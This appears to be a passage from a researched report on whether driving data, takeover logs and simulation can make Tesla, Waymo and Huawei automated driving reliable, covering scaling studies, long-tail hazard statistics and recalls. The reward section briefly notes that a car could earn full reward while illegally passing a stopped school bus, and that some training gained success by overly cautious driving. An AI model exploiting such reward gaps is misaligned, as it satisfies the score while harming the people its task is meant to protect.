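Laboratory studies can isolate the effect of data by holding the model fixed and varying only the amount, whereas field records mix too many changes together. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a simple driving model by imitation on ten datasets, doubling the size each time from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The model used images from a front camera to plan the next three seconds. In an open-loop test on roads from other regions, the researchers measured how far the end of the plan was from where the human driver had gone.

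Their results fit a power law above a floor:

E(h) = 0.543 + 1.358 · h^(−0.396)

E is the error relative to its value after 16 hours of data, and h is the number of hours. The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but the first term, the floor, stays constant. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581, so even unlimited data of the same kind would cut the remaining error by less than 7 percent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000 and 5 percent about 273,000. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because when the researchers fitted the curve only to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would bring the error down to a level that actually took 8,192.

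A company with Tesla's fleet can accumulate the hours quickly. Assuming an average speed of 35 miles per hour, its customers together drive 273,000 hours with FSD in about six hours of an ordinary day. The floor on the failure rate is a bigger obstacle, because more driving of the same kind does not lower it.

A better model can reach the same result with less data. When Naumann and colleagues replaced the network's image-processing part with one about twice the size, the new network needed around 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's result at 8,192 hours. That is 63 percent less data, and for lane changes it needed 78 percent less. Adding two side cameras made little difference overall, but reduced the error by 4 to 5 percent in turns and lane changes.

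The exponent of about −0.4 in this study describes how closely a planned path matches a human one, which is weak evidence of how often the car would fail. It is different from the growth exponent in the reliability law.

The closed-loop results were only loosely connected to open-loop error. The researchers ran their models in a simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far each drove before leaving the drivable area. The distance improved with up to 256 hours of data and then levelled off at around 1 kilometre, while open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Neither altering the training images to look more like the simulator's nor enlarging the planning part of the network increased the distance.

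A kilometre between failures is far worse than any car on sale manages, so this plateau reflects the deliberately simple model more than the limits of automated driving. Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the plateau to the drift that Ross and colleagues analysed, and suggest adding corrective examples, as DAgger does. If they are right, an hour of a fleet's takeovers could improve a model much more than an hour of its ordinary driving.

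### Other scaling studies

Baniodeh and colleagues found a closer link between data and closed-loop driving in a 2025 scaling study at Waymo. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that their open-loop and closed-loop results agreed better than those in earlier work. The Waymo team also worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, which supports the NVIDIA finding that data and model size need to grow together.

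Jeon and colleagues trained their own imitation model on recorded traffic from Waymo's public dataset. The model received a map and the positions of nearby vehicles, but no camera images. In closed-loop simulation, it collided and left the road less often as the training data grew, but the gains flattened after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or only about 50 hours of driving. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning on at most 10,000 scenes, had far fewer collisions and covered 99 percent of the distance to its goals.

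The researchers also examined what the models had learned internally. With more data, the imitation model got better at ignoring distant vehicles that did not matter, but in near-collisions the models still tended to detect the dangerous vehicle too late. This late detection may explain the plateau, since most recorded driving is uneventful and a model can copy it well without learning to detect danger. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

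The training method can also change the curve. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DriveVLA-W0* that a planned path, which is only a few numbers, gives a large network too little to learn from. They therefore trained their network to predict future camera images as well as the path, using 70 million frames from more than a million clips, with extra examples of dangerous situations. Predicting images helped more as the dataset grew. But they tested on only 100 difficult scenarios, a small sample for judging how rare the remaining failures are.

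In these curves, the benefit of extra data depends on the model, the training method and the choice of clips, so a company whose progress stalls can sometimes restart it by changing one of these. The curves don't show whether the last critical takeovers will disappear.

### Why a better version does not prove that takeovers helped

If a new version goes twice as far between critical takeovers as the old one, the extra takeover logs it was trained on may not be the reason, because Tesla usually changes other things too. Hetzner points out that version 13's highway figures reflected the one-time switch of networks and came only from cars with Tesla's newer computer. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* describes changes to how version 14.3 handles parking and emergency vehicles, as well as a rewritten compiler, the program that prepares the software to run on the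 car's chip. Faster software gives the car more time to react even if the model has learned nothing new.

The driving changes as well. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's newsletter, reports from Tesla's figures that the non-highway share of supervised miles rose from 36 to 42 percent in a year. Suppose the software needs one critical takeover every 800 miles in cities and every 4,000 on highways. At a 36 percent city share, the average is:

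1 / (0.36/800 + 0.64/4,000) ≈ 1,640 miles

At 42 percent it drops to about 1,490, although the software is the same. This shift would hide part of a real improvement, while a shift towards highways would make the software seem to improve even if it hadn't changed.

Tesla acknowledges the problem in its own fleet comparisons. They separate driving by road type but not by traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity, any of which can affect whether an owner turns the system on. Owners' growing trust in the system can also lower the takeover rate without any change in its driving.

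Comparing the same people on both versions removes some of these differences. The tracker analysis found only 17 volunteers with usable figures for both 13 and 14, and 12 of them did at least as well on 14. But it included only people who had a critical takeover on each version, so it left out everyone whose critical takeovers had stopped altogether, the people who would show a real improvement most clearly.

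Retesting a single failure is also an unreliable way to check whether it has been fixed. AMCI's director, Guy Mangiamele, said FSD could handle the same stretch of road many times and then "inexplicably fail the next time". If a car fails at a junction once in 20 attempts, it has a 60 percent chance of passing ten times in a row even if nothing has been fixed.

A fair test would train two models that differ only in whether their data include takeover logs, then assign them at random to similar cars. Ren and colleagues did something close to this in simulation. A road test would need roughly 100 critical takeovers in the group without the logs to reliably detect a 37 percent reduction. At one critical takeover every 1,750 miles, each group would have to drive about 170,000 miles. Tesla's customers drive enough miles for both groups in about 15 minutes. Separating critical takeovers from those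 made out of impatience would take longer, but Tesla has more than enough miles to measure how much its takeover data help.

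## Rare situations that driving logs miss

Takeover logs cover only situations the fleet has already encountered. The risk from other situations depends on how many kinds of hazard exist and how often hazards occur.

### A long tail and a short one

Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of hazard, and each occurs once in 10 billion miles on average. One might be a horse loose on a slip road, another a mattress falling off a lorry in a tunnel. Each kind is extremely rare, but together they produce a hazard every 100,000 miles:

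100,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

If hazards occur at random, the chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind after D miles is:

P(never met) = e^(−D / 10 billion)

After 10 billion miles, the chance that the fleet has never encountered a given kind of hazard is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. By then the fleet has encountered about 100,000 hazards, but about 37,000 kinds are still missing from its logs, and it encounters one of those every 270,000 miles on average.

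Now suppose there are only 100 kinds of rare situation, with the same overall rate. Each kind occurs once in 10 million miles, so after 10 billion miles the fleet has encountered every kind about 1,000 times.

| Fleet miles | Long tail: kinds never met | Long tail: miles between new kinds | Short tail: kinds never met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 99.9% | 100,000 | 37% |
| 100 million | 99% | 101,000 | practically none |
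| 1 billion | 90% | 111,000 | none |
| 10 billion | 37% | 272,000 | none |
| 18 billion | 17% | 605,000 | none |
| 30 billion | 5% | 2 million | none |

Hazards per mile are the same in both cases, so a company cannot tell from that rate alone which tail it faces.

In the long-tail example, new kinds would be 700,000 miles apart after 19.5 billion miles, a total Tesla's fleet should reach within weeks. But every kind is equally rare in that example, so new ones run out quickly, whereas real hazards range from fairly uncommon to almost unheard of. If the *k*th most common kind occurs at a rate proportional to 1/*k*², the distance between new kinds grows only with the square root of the miles driven (a growth exponent of 0.5). Starting from 270,000 miles after 10 billion miles of driving, that distance would reach 700,000 miles after about 66 billion and 2.7 million after a trillion.

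### Estimating what nobody has seen

A fleet can estimate the chance that its next hazard will be new without knowing how many kinds exist. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next hazard is new ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of hazards recorded so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once. The reasoning is that if someone removed one record at random, the chance that no others of its kind remained would be N₁/N. In the long-tail example, about 36,800 of the 100,000 recorded hazards are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 37 percent, which is correct. In the short-tail example, no hazard is the only one of its kind, so the estimate is zero.

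The estimate is accurate if the sample is large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62 divided by the number of records. The typical error is therefore at most a quarter of a percentage point with 100,000 records, but it could be eight points with 100.

However, one example may not be enough to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to kinds of situation with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. In the long-tail example, 30 billion miles would leave 5 percent of kinds unseen, but a model that needed five examples of each kind would need 92 billion miles for the same coverage.

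The result also depends on how finely engineers classify hazards. Far fewer hazards will look new if engineers label every blocked lane "roadworks" than if they separate a closed ramp from a row of cones in the next lane. The standard estimate also assumes that the records are independent and that the mix of hazards stays the same, but the mix changes when a fleet moves into new cities or changes its software.

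### The curse of rarity

Even after a fleet has recorded a rare hazard, a model may learn little from it. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Communications* in 2024), Liu and Feng trace the long-tail problem to the rarity of dangerous events and the many ways driving scenes can vary, each of which makes the other worse.

If one clip in a million shows a certain hazard and the model trains on random batches of 1,000 clips, only about one batch in 1,000 will contain the hazard. Even in that batch, 999 ordinary clips will dilute its effect on training. Choosing clips for their danger or novelty helps a great deal, but only with hazards that a car has recorded.

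The variety of driving scenes makes rare situations harder to cover. If ten features describe a scene, such as the weather, the road layout and the nearest road user, and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. A fleet may have plenty of data on every feature but none on a particular combination.

Liu and Feng compare the problem to detecting a rare disease, where it is hard to catch most cases without also flagging many healthy people. Suppose a car's software recognises every hazard in the long-tail example but also raises a false alarm once every 1,000 miles. It would raise 100 false alarms for every real hazard.

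### Dangerous moments that end safely

Recorded driving also gives a misleading picture of how dangerous moments end, because nearly all the recorded ones end safely. This matters for world models, which generate video of how a scene would unfold if the car followed a given path. Developers can use these models to compare paths before choosing one.

In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested world models on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in real crashes. Each model received one frame from just before the impact and the path the camera car went on to take, but no information about how anyone else would move. Given a frame from half a second before the crash, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted it in only 9 and 12 of the scenes. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the generated video either had the car leave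 the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping, or kept the gap to the other vehicle from closing, and in one case a van disappeared from Vista's video.

The researchers then trained their own model on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and accident video, and gave extra weight to the parts of each image showing other road users. It predicted 86 of the 100 crashes. It also falsely predicted a crash in 8 percent of 50 uneventful clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2 percent for the other two models.

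The new model had an advantage because its training videos came from the same collection as the test crashes. But it rarely predicted crashes in the uneventful clips, so it had not simply learned to associate that footage with accidents. Its main practical drawback is that it takes 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame clip, far too long for a moving car. A false-alarm rate of 8 percent would also be a serious problem on the road, where almost every moment is uneventful.

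Takeovers add to this bias. When a car heads for toppled cones and the driver grabs the wheel, the log shows a dangerous approach followed by a safe outcome. A world model trained on thousands of such logs may learn that cars heading for cones usually miss them. The more reliable the drivers are, the fewer crashes the logs contain. If the logs mark the moment of takeover, the model can learn that a human changed the outcome, but not what would have happened otherwise. This is less of a problem for a model that only copies the driver, because the log shows a reasonable response.

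Tesla is well placed to correct the bias because it can also collect data from manual driving. Its US customers drive 82 million miles a day manually. If each vehicle has one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles, the national average, that driving would include about 270 such crashes a day. The crashes would show human mistakes, not the driving model's, but a world model could still learn from them how collisions unfold. Developers can also generate crashes artificially.

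### What Waymo's cars still get wrong

Waymo's driverless fleet has traveled more than 200 million miles. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company had reached 15 US cities by August and that its cars kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls involved an unusual combination of two familiar conditions, a police officer directing traffic and a blocked view. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The car had to retain an instruction from someone it could no longer see. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

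A self-driving car can also recognise a rare hazard but respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As a first remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if fast roads might be flooded. These restrictions reduce the danger immediately but do not teach the car to handle a flood.

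Closed freeway lanes have been the most persistent problem. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, and the Phoenix and Bay Area incidents described earlier followed within about six months. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo suspended or restricted freeway driving, changed the software to recognise work zones better and slow down near them, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

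*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the problem happened at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo issued another update. Days later, three cars entered lanes marked closed with cones. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the US. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles.

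If the fleet was still driving four million miles a week, the eight autumn cases happened about once every 2.6 million miles. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane events behind the new recall. But people work in these zones, so a single failure could be fatal. The failures also came in clusters. Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to as well. The records therefore don't meet the Good-Turing estimate's requirement that they be independent.

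### A familiar bus and a new error

School buses are common, and Waymo's trouble with them began with a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations, and Waymo reported no collisions.

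On this account, the software did not behave this way before August, so no earlier log could have shown the failure, however many miles the fleet had driven. NHTSA was less sure that the problem was new. In the file that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it judged earlier incidents likely because the fleet had driven over 100 million miles.

Waymo updated every affected car by November 17, 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo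 said the fix was complete, though in at least one of them a remote assistant had given the car wrong advice.

Waymo's later record may be better. The company says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can break school-bus rules without getting a citation.

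### Tesla at railway crossings

Teslas have had trouble with railway crossings since at least May 2024. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2025), an Ohio driver reported that month that their Tesla, with FSD engaged, went through the lowered arm of a crossing although the signals had been flashing for several seconds. The letter also cites NBC News, which found at least six owners with similar stories.

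In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* as part of an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The agency had received 62 complaints, and it defined the alleged defect to include violations at railway crossings.

凤凰网's *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026) describes two more cases from 2026. One Tesla broke through a lowered barrier in West Covina, California, in March without braking, and another did much the same in Texas a month later. In the August incident that Lambert reported, the car approached at about 9 mph while the lights were flashing and the horn was audible. It slowed briefly, then tried to cross until the driver braked. By then, NBC News had counted more than 40 cases.

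A fleet as large as Tesla's must pass many crossings every day, so a lack of examples probably doesn't explain the failures. The cases are better evidence that some failures persist after repeated retraining. They don't show how often the cars fail. FSD mileage grew more than fivefold between late 2024 and August 2026, so the number of incidents could have risen even as each crossing became safer. NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing data, including monthly miles driven with FSD and whether each incident happened at a crossing.

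Waymo's failures around closed lanes and school buses also recurred after a fix. Regulators' files over-represent such failures because a repeated error is more likely to lead to a recall than a one-off. The flooding recall is an exception, as its chronology lists a single event. The files are therefore better evidence of how well companies fix known problems than of how many unknown ones remain.

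### Why a new situation need not be a failure

Even with a long tail of rare hazards, a car can be safe if it handles most new ones correctly. In the example, the car meets a new kind of hazard every 270,000 miles. If each one caused a police-reported crash, new hazards alone would make the car crash slightly more often than the average vehicle. If the model handles nine in ten correctly, new hazards cause a crash every 2.7 million miles, and if it handles 99 in 100, every 27 million.

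A model that generalises as Tesla expects should handle many rare hazards, since a horse, a cow and a deer on the road all require much the same response. If learning one kind of hazard prepares the model for about 1,000 related kinds, the long tail of 100,000 kinds is effectively the short tail of 100, and a fleet would need millions of miles rather than billions to cover it.

The Wisconsin experiment gives some support for this. The researchers tested their world model on video from a research van as a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of it, sometimes from behind a parked car. They had not trained the model on any footage from the van. Once the dummy started to cross, the model favoured braking in all 30 decisions, while Vista did so in 30 percent. Before the dummy moved, the new model wrongly favoured braking in three of 30 decisions. The test was small and at low speed, and a pedestrian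 crossing the road is not a rare hazard, but the model did transfer to a new camera and place.

Grouping fails in Koopman's example of a road worker holding a stop sign, because a car that applied what it had learned from ordinary stop signs would do the wrong thing.

The car can sometimes stay safe by stopping, even when it doesn't understand what it sees. Stopping would have been enough at the flooded road, because the car had noticed the water. But stopping doesn't help when the car fails to recognise the hazard, as apparently happened in some of the freeway work zones, or when it would leave the car on a railway track.

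Caution also leads to needless stops. With one false alarm per 1,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would make 4,000 of them each week. Reducing false alarms usually means missing some real hazards.

### What would settle it

The disagreement comes down to one quantity that a company could measure, the share of new hazards that the car mishandles. The rate of failures from new kinds is:

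failures per mile = hazards per mile × share that are new × share of new ones mishandled

In the long-tail example at 10 billion miles, if the car mishandles one new hazard in 100, the failure rate is 1/100,000 × 0.37 × 0.01, or one failure per 27 million miles.

Tesla's argument requires the last factor to be small, and not much larger than the failure rate for familiar hazards. If Koopman is right, it will stay high however well the car handles familiar ones. To measure it, a company would have to log the new hazards the car handled as well as those that led to a takeover, because otherwise every new hazard on record would be a failure.

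The share of failures that are new is easier to estimate. At the volunteers' rate of one critical takeover per 1,750 miles, Tesla's fleet would produce about 22,000 a day. Engineers could pick 2,000 at random and search the archive for earlier examples of the same situations. If 200 had no earlier example, about 10 percent of critical takeovers would come from new kinds of situation, give or take 1.3 percentage points. The other 90 percent would be failures that earlier training had not fixed, and Tesla would gain more from better retraining than from more miles.

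The company would need to repeat the count for each major software version and each new city, since the school-bus failures show that an update can create a new kind of error in a familiar place. But if it checks the figures every week and removes the driver the first time they fall below its limit, the low figure may be due to chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this with an estimate that stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. It was designed for auditing AI models on user interactions, so a carmaker would have to adapt it to hazards that arrive in clusters.

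Someone would also have to define the categories before the count begins. A broad category such as "roadworks" would cover both the closed ramps in Phoenix and the cones in the Bay Area, so the second failure would not count as new.

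## Training on simulated versions of rare events

A fleet may record a rare hazard only once, and a model learns little from a single clip. Developers can get more out of the clip by rebuilding the scene in a simulator, changing what the other road users do, and letting the model drive through it many times. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that university researchers built with the Chinese technology company Huawei.

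### From a log to a practice ground

Li and colleagues used a simple simulator to look for failures instead of waiting for a human to take over. They ran a trained driving model on ordinary logs and checked whether the path it planned in each scene would have hit a recorded road user or left the road. They flagged 5,340 of about 52,000 scenes this way. In their design, disengagements are only one of several possible sources of scenes.

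The next step is to rebuild the flagged scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones. The simulator can then show what the car's cameras would have seen from places the real car never went. Because it stores other vehicles separately from the background, engineers can move or remove them.

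A second network, the behaviour world model, generates new movements for the surrounding traffic. It can shift the destinations of nearby road users by up to a metre, which gives close variations of the original event. It can also pick one of the nearest road users and send it to within a metre or two of where the car is heading, which tends to produce an aggressive cut-in. The software discards variations that are physically implausible or take vehicles off the road.

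The model then practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning. Training concentrates on the moments when it failed or came close to failing.

### Rewarding a safe outcome

The published version scores each step of a drive as follows:

reward = C · A · (5 · progress + 5 · gap + 2 · comfort) / 12

C is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one stationary object and 0 if it hits a moving road user. A is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. Progress ranges from 0 to 1. The gap term is 1 if the car is more than a second from any collision at current speeds, and comfort is 1 if the braking and steering are gentle. Both are 0 otherwise.

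Suppose the car reaches the toppled cones while a van is passing on the left. With invented values for progress, the scores might be:

| What the car does | C | Progress | Gap | Comfort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges cleanly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Waits behind the cones | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Clips a cone | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Hits the van | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

Waiting earns two-thirds of the maximum score, so an overly cautious model can do fairly well. But a collision scores zero rather than a large negative number. If the car received one score for the whole manoeuvre, merging would beat waiting on average until the chance of hitting the van reached one in three. Li and colleagues accept that hand-written rewards may not capture everything people want from a driver. Their formula also has no term for traffic signals or school buses. A car that drove past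 a stopped school bus without hitting anyone could earn the maximum score, so a developer would have to add a term that penalises doing so.

A model that pursues reward alone may forget how to drive normally. Training therefore maximises the reward minus a penalty for change:

total reward − λ · KL(new model, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities for its possible actions differ from the original's, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. The researchers also mix in ordinary driving. For Huawei's system, they combined 1 million generated clips with 5 million ordinary ones, so about 17 percent of the clips were synthetic. That is close to the 20 percent share of takeover data that worked best for Gao and colleagues.

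### Results on rare scenes

Li and colleagues tested the method on 288 difficult scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, none of which the model had trained on. To succeed, the model had to drive for four seconds without crashing or leaving the road. The last column combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Further training | Success | Progress score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
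| Supervised training on rare logs | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare logs | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic replays | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Practice in rebuilt scenes, without the behaviour world model | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full method | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

The full method removed 58 percent of the base model's failures. Supervised training on the rare logs removed about 3 percent, which could easily be due to chance in a test of this size.

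The success rate is misleading without the progress score. Training on synthetic replays brought the success rate within two points of the full method's, but the progress score fell by 30 percent, so the model was avoiding trouble partly by driving more cautiously. The full method made about as much progress as the base model. However, adding the behaviour world model lowered the progress score from 56.74 to 47.66, so extra caution may explain some of the 11 points it added to the success rate.

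The test favours the method in two ways. The scenes run in the same simulator that produced the training data, and a model can pass by delaying a crash until the fifth second.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much ordinary driving data would have produced the same gain. They had trained the base model on about half of the available scenes, and after World Engine training it outperformed a model trained on all of them. By extending the trend, they estimated that matching the gain would take about ten times more pre-training data, though they give 14 times on their project page. Both figures are extrapolations, because the largest dataset they tested was only about twice the size of the base model's. The true figure could be higher, because extra data improved NVIDIA's driving model less than expected from the trend in its smaller datasets.

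### Huawei's production system

Li and colleagues applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which runs on more than a million cars, because improvements to a small research model might not carry over to a strong one. They trained the base model on over 80,000 hours of driving from more than 100 cities, then compared it with the post-trained version in simulations that ran on the car's computer.

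| Simulated cases | Event | Change after World Engine |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | Cut-in collisions | −45.5% |
| 643 rare cut-ins | Dangerously short times to collision | −13.4% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with moving road users | −13.2% |
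| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with stationary objects | −20.0% |

Training on rare events evidently did not make the model worse at common ones. The search found proportionally fewer failures in this stronger model than in the small one, but training on them still helped. This suggests the method can remain useful as a system improves and takeovers become scarce.

The researchers then drove about 200 km in Shanghai, two runs by day and one at night. The post-trained model needed no disengagements and the base model needed one, a difference that could easily be chance over such a short distance. In that case, a driver who had not noticed the test car began to merge in front of it. The base model tried to accelerate, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the post-trained model slowed early.

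### What the method cannot reach

World Engine finds only the kinds of failure already in the logs, so it cannot help with hazards the fleet has not yet encountered. Once the fleet has recorded a hazard, though, World Engine can reduce the driving needed to collect more examples. In the earlier long-tail example, if one recording of each kind of hazard were enough to generate the rest, the fleet would need only about a third of the miles it would need to record five of each.

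The rebuilt images also degrade when the car strays far from the recorded path. This is a problem because the right response to a sudden hazard may be a large swerve. The behaviour world model is less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars, which may be why collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell less than cut-in collisions.

Tesla's argument relies on repeating the cycle of failure and retraining many times. Li and colleagues used only one round because repeated rounds tended to destabilise their nuPlan model. They suspect that a network with 58.3 million parameters is too small to learn from new corrections without damaging old skills, and leave open whether a larger one would avoid this problem.

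### Adding a pedestrian who was never there

Driving logs don't need to contain a hazard if engineers can add it to a simulated scene. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 140 real street scenes and added a vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. The pedestrian came into view 1.1 to 2 seconds before a collision would occur. After each round of training, they generated more of the cases that the model still got wrong.

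Their models were much larger than the nuPlan one, and training stayed stable for five rounds. One of them, ReCogDrive, avoided a predicted collision in 76.5 percent of test checks, up from 39 percent. Most of the gain came from slowing before it reached the vehicle blocking its view. It was still poor at braking harder once the pedestrian appeared.

For every scene with a pedestrian, Luo and colleagues also made one without. When they left the pedestrian-free scenes out of the training data, the model learned to brake indiscriminately. Its collision-free rate rose to 94.4 percent, but its progress on empty streets fell to a third of what it was with those scenes included.

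The researchers then tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track, with a pedestrian dummy and a safety driver. The versions ranked in a different order on the track than they had in the simulator.

| Version of the model | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.3% | 1 of 5 |
| After training on examples from an expert program | 42.9% | 4 of 5 |
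| After closed-loop training in the simulator | 85.9% | 2 of 5 |

The version trained in closed loop did best in simulation, so a developer who relied on the simulator alone would have chosen it. But it was travelling at 4.4 metres per second when the dummy appeared, while the version trained on examples had slowed to 2.9. Luo and colleagues think the closed-loop training may have put too much weight on the first point of each planned path and neglected the rest. Five runs of each version are too few to show which is safer.

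Learning one rare event can also slow the learning of the next. When the researchers then taught ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs, it stopped correctly in 35.8 percent of tests, compared with 66.7 percent for a copy without the pedestrian training. Thousands of separate rare events would be hard to teach this way unless larger models or a better mix of data remove the interference.

Engineers also have to think of a hazard before they can insert it into a simulation. They can easily think of a hidden pedestrian, but are less likely to think of the hidden police officer in Waymo's November recall.

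### Waymo's generated scenes

Waymo uses its World Model, announced in February 2026, to try to simulate events that are missing from its driving logs and that its engineers might not imagine. The system builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so the system can draw on events that no Waymo car has encountered. Waymo trained the system further to generate lidar data along with camera images.

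Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, by placing road users and changing the road layout, or by steering the car along a different route. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded street. The company says that when a route includes views the original cameras never recorded, splatting breaks down but its model stays realistic.

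The announcement gives no figures for how much the World Model has improved the cars' driving, so its contribution to safety is unknown. Simulating a scene also doesn't ensure that the cars can handle it. Waymo showed its simulated flood about two months before one of its cars drove into floodwater in April 2026. The company may not have trained the car on scenes like that one, or the training may not have carried over to real floods.

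It is harder to check whether a simulation is realistic when nobody has recorded the event. Researchers can compare a splatted scene with the original recording, but they have no such recording for a generated elephant, which may look right but move wrongly. Running the Wisconsin researchers' test on Waymo's model, using real crashes that were not in its training data, would show whether it also tends to leave out the crash.

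### Waymo's virtual human driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced Reference Driver (ReD), a computer model of how a careful, competent person avoids a crash. Engineers can place ReD in the same simulated conflict as a Waymo car and compare the outcomes. ReD is a benchmark and does not train the car. It addresses a gap in rewards like World Engine's, which count a crash as a failure even if no human could have avoided it.

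*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains how the virtual driver works. The virtual driver expects others to follow the rules of the road and predicts a range of paths for the other vehicle. If that vehicle drifts out of its lane, surprise builds up. Once the surprise passes a threshold, the virtual driver compares a limited number of manoeuvres and picks the one with the best expected outcome.

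The researchers compared the virtual driver with people in three kinds of conflict. In one version of a test with an oncoming car, most of the human participants crashed, and the virtual driver crashed in 82.3 percent of runs. When it could consider ten times as many manoeuvres, it crashed in 51.6 percent, so some of its crashes came from a human-like limit on planning. In an intersection test not used to tune it, its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

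This is good evidence that the virtual driver behaves like a person in those situations, each of which involved only one other vehicle. It is not evidence that Waymo's cars have become safer. When Waymo introduced ReD, it reported no comparison between the model and its cars.

Waymo has such a comparison for an older reference model, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the conflict. Scanlon (2026) reports that in 16 simulated conflicts, the Waymo system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The Waymo system reduced serious injury risk by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for NIEON. The two-collision difference is small, but the Waymo system also had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every simulated event.

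*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars on real roads had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. That result covers the whole system, so it cannot show what either tool contributed.

### Teacher or starting point

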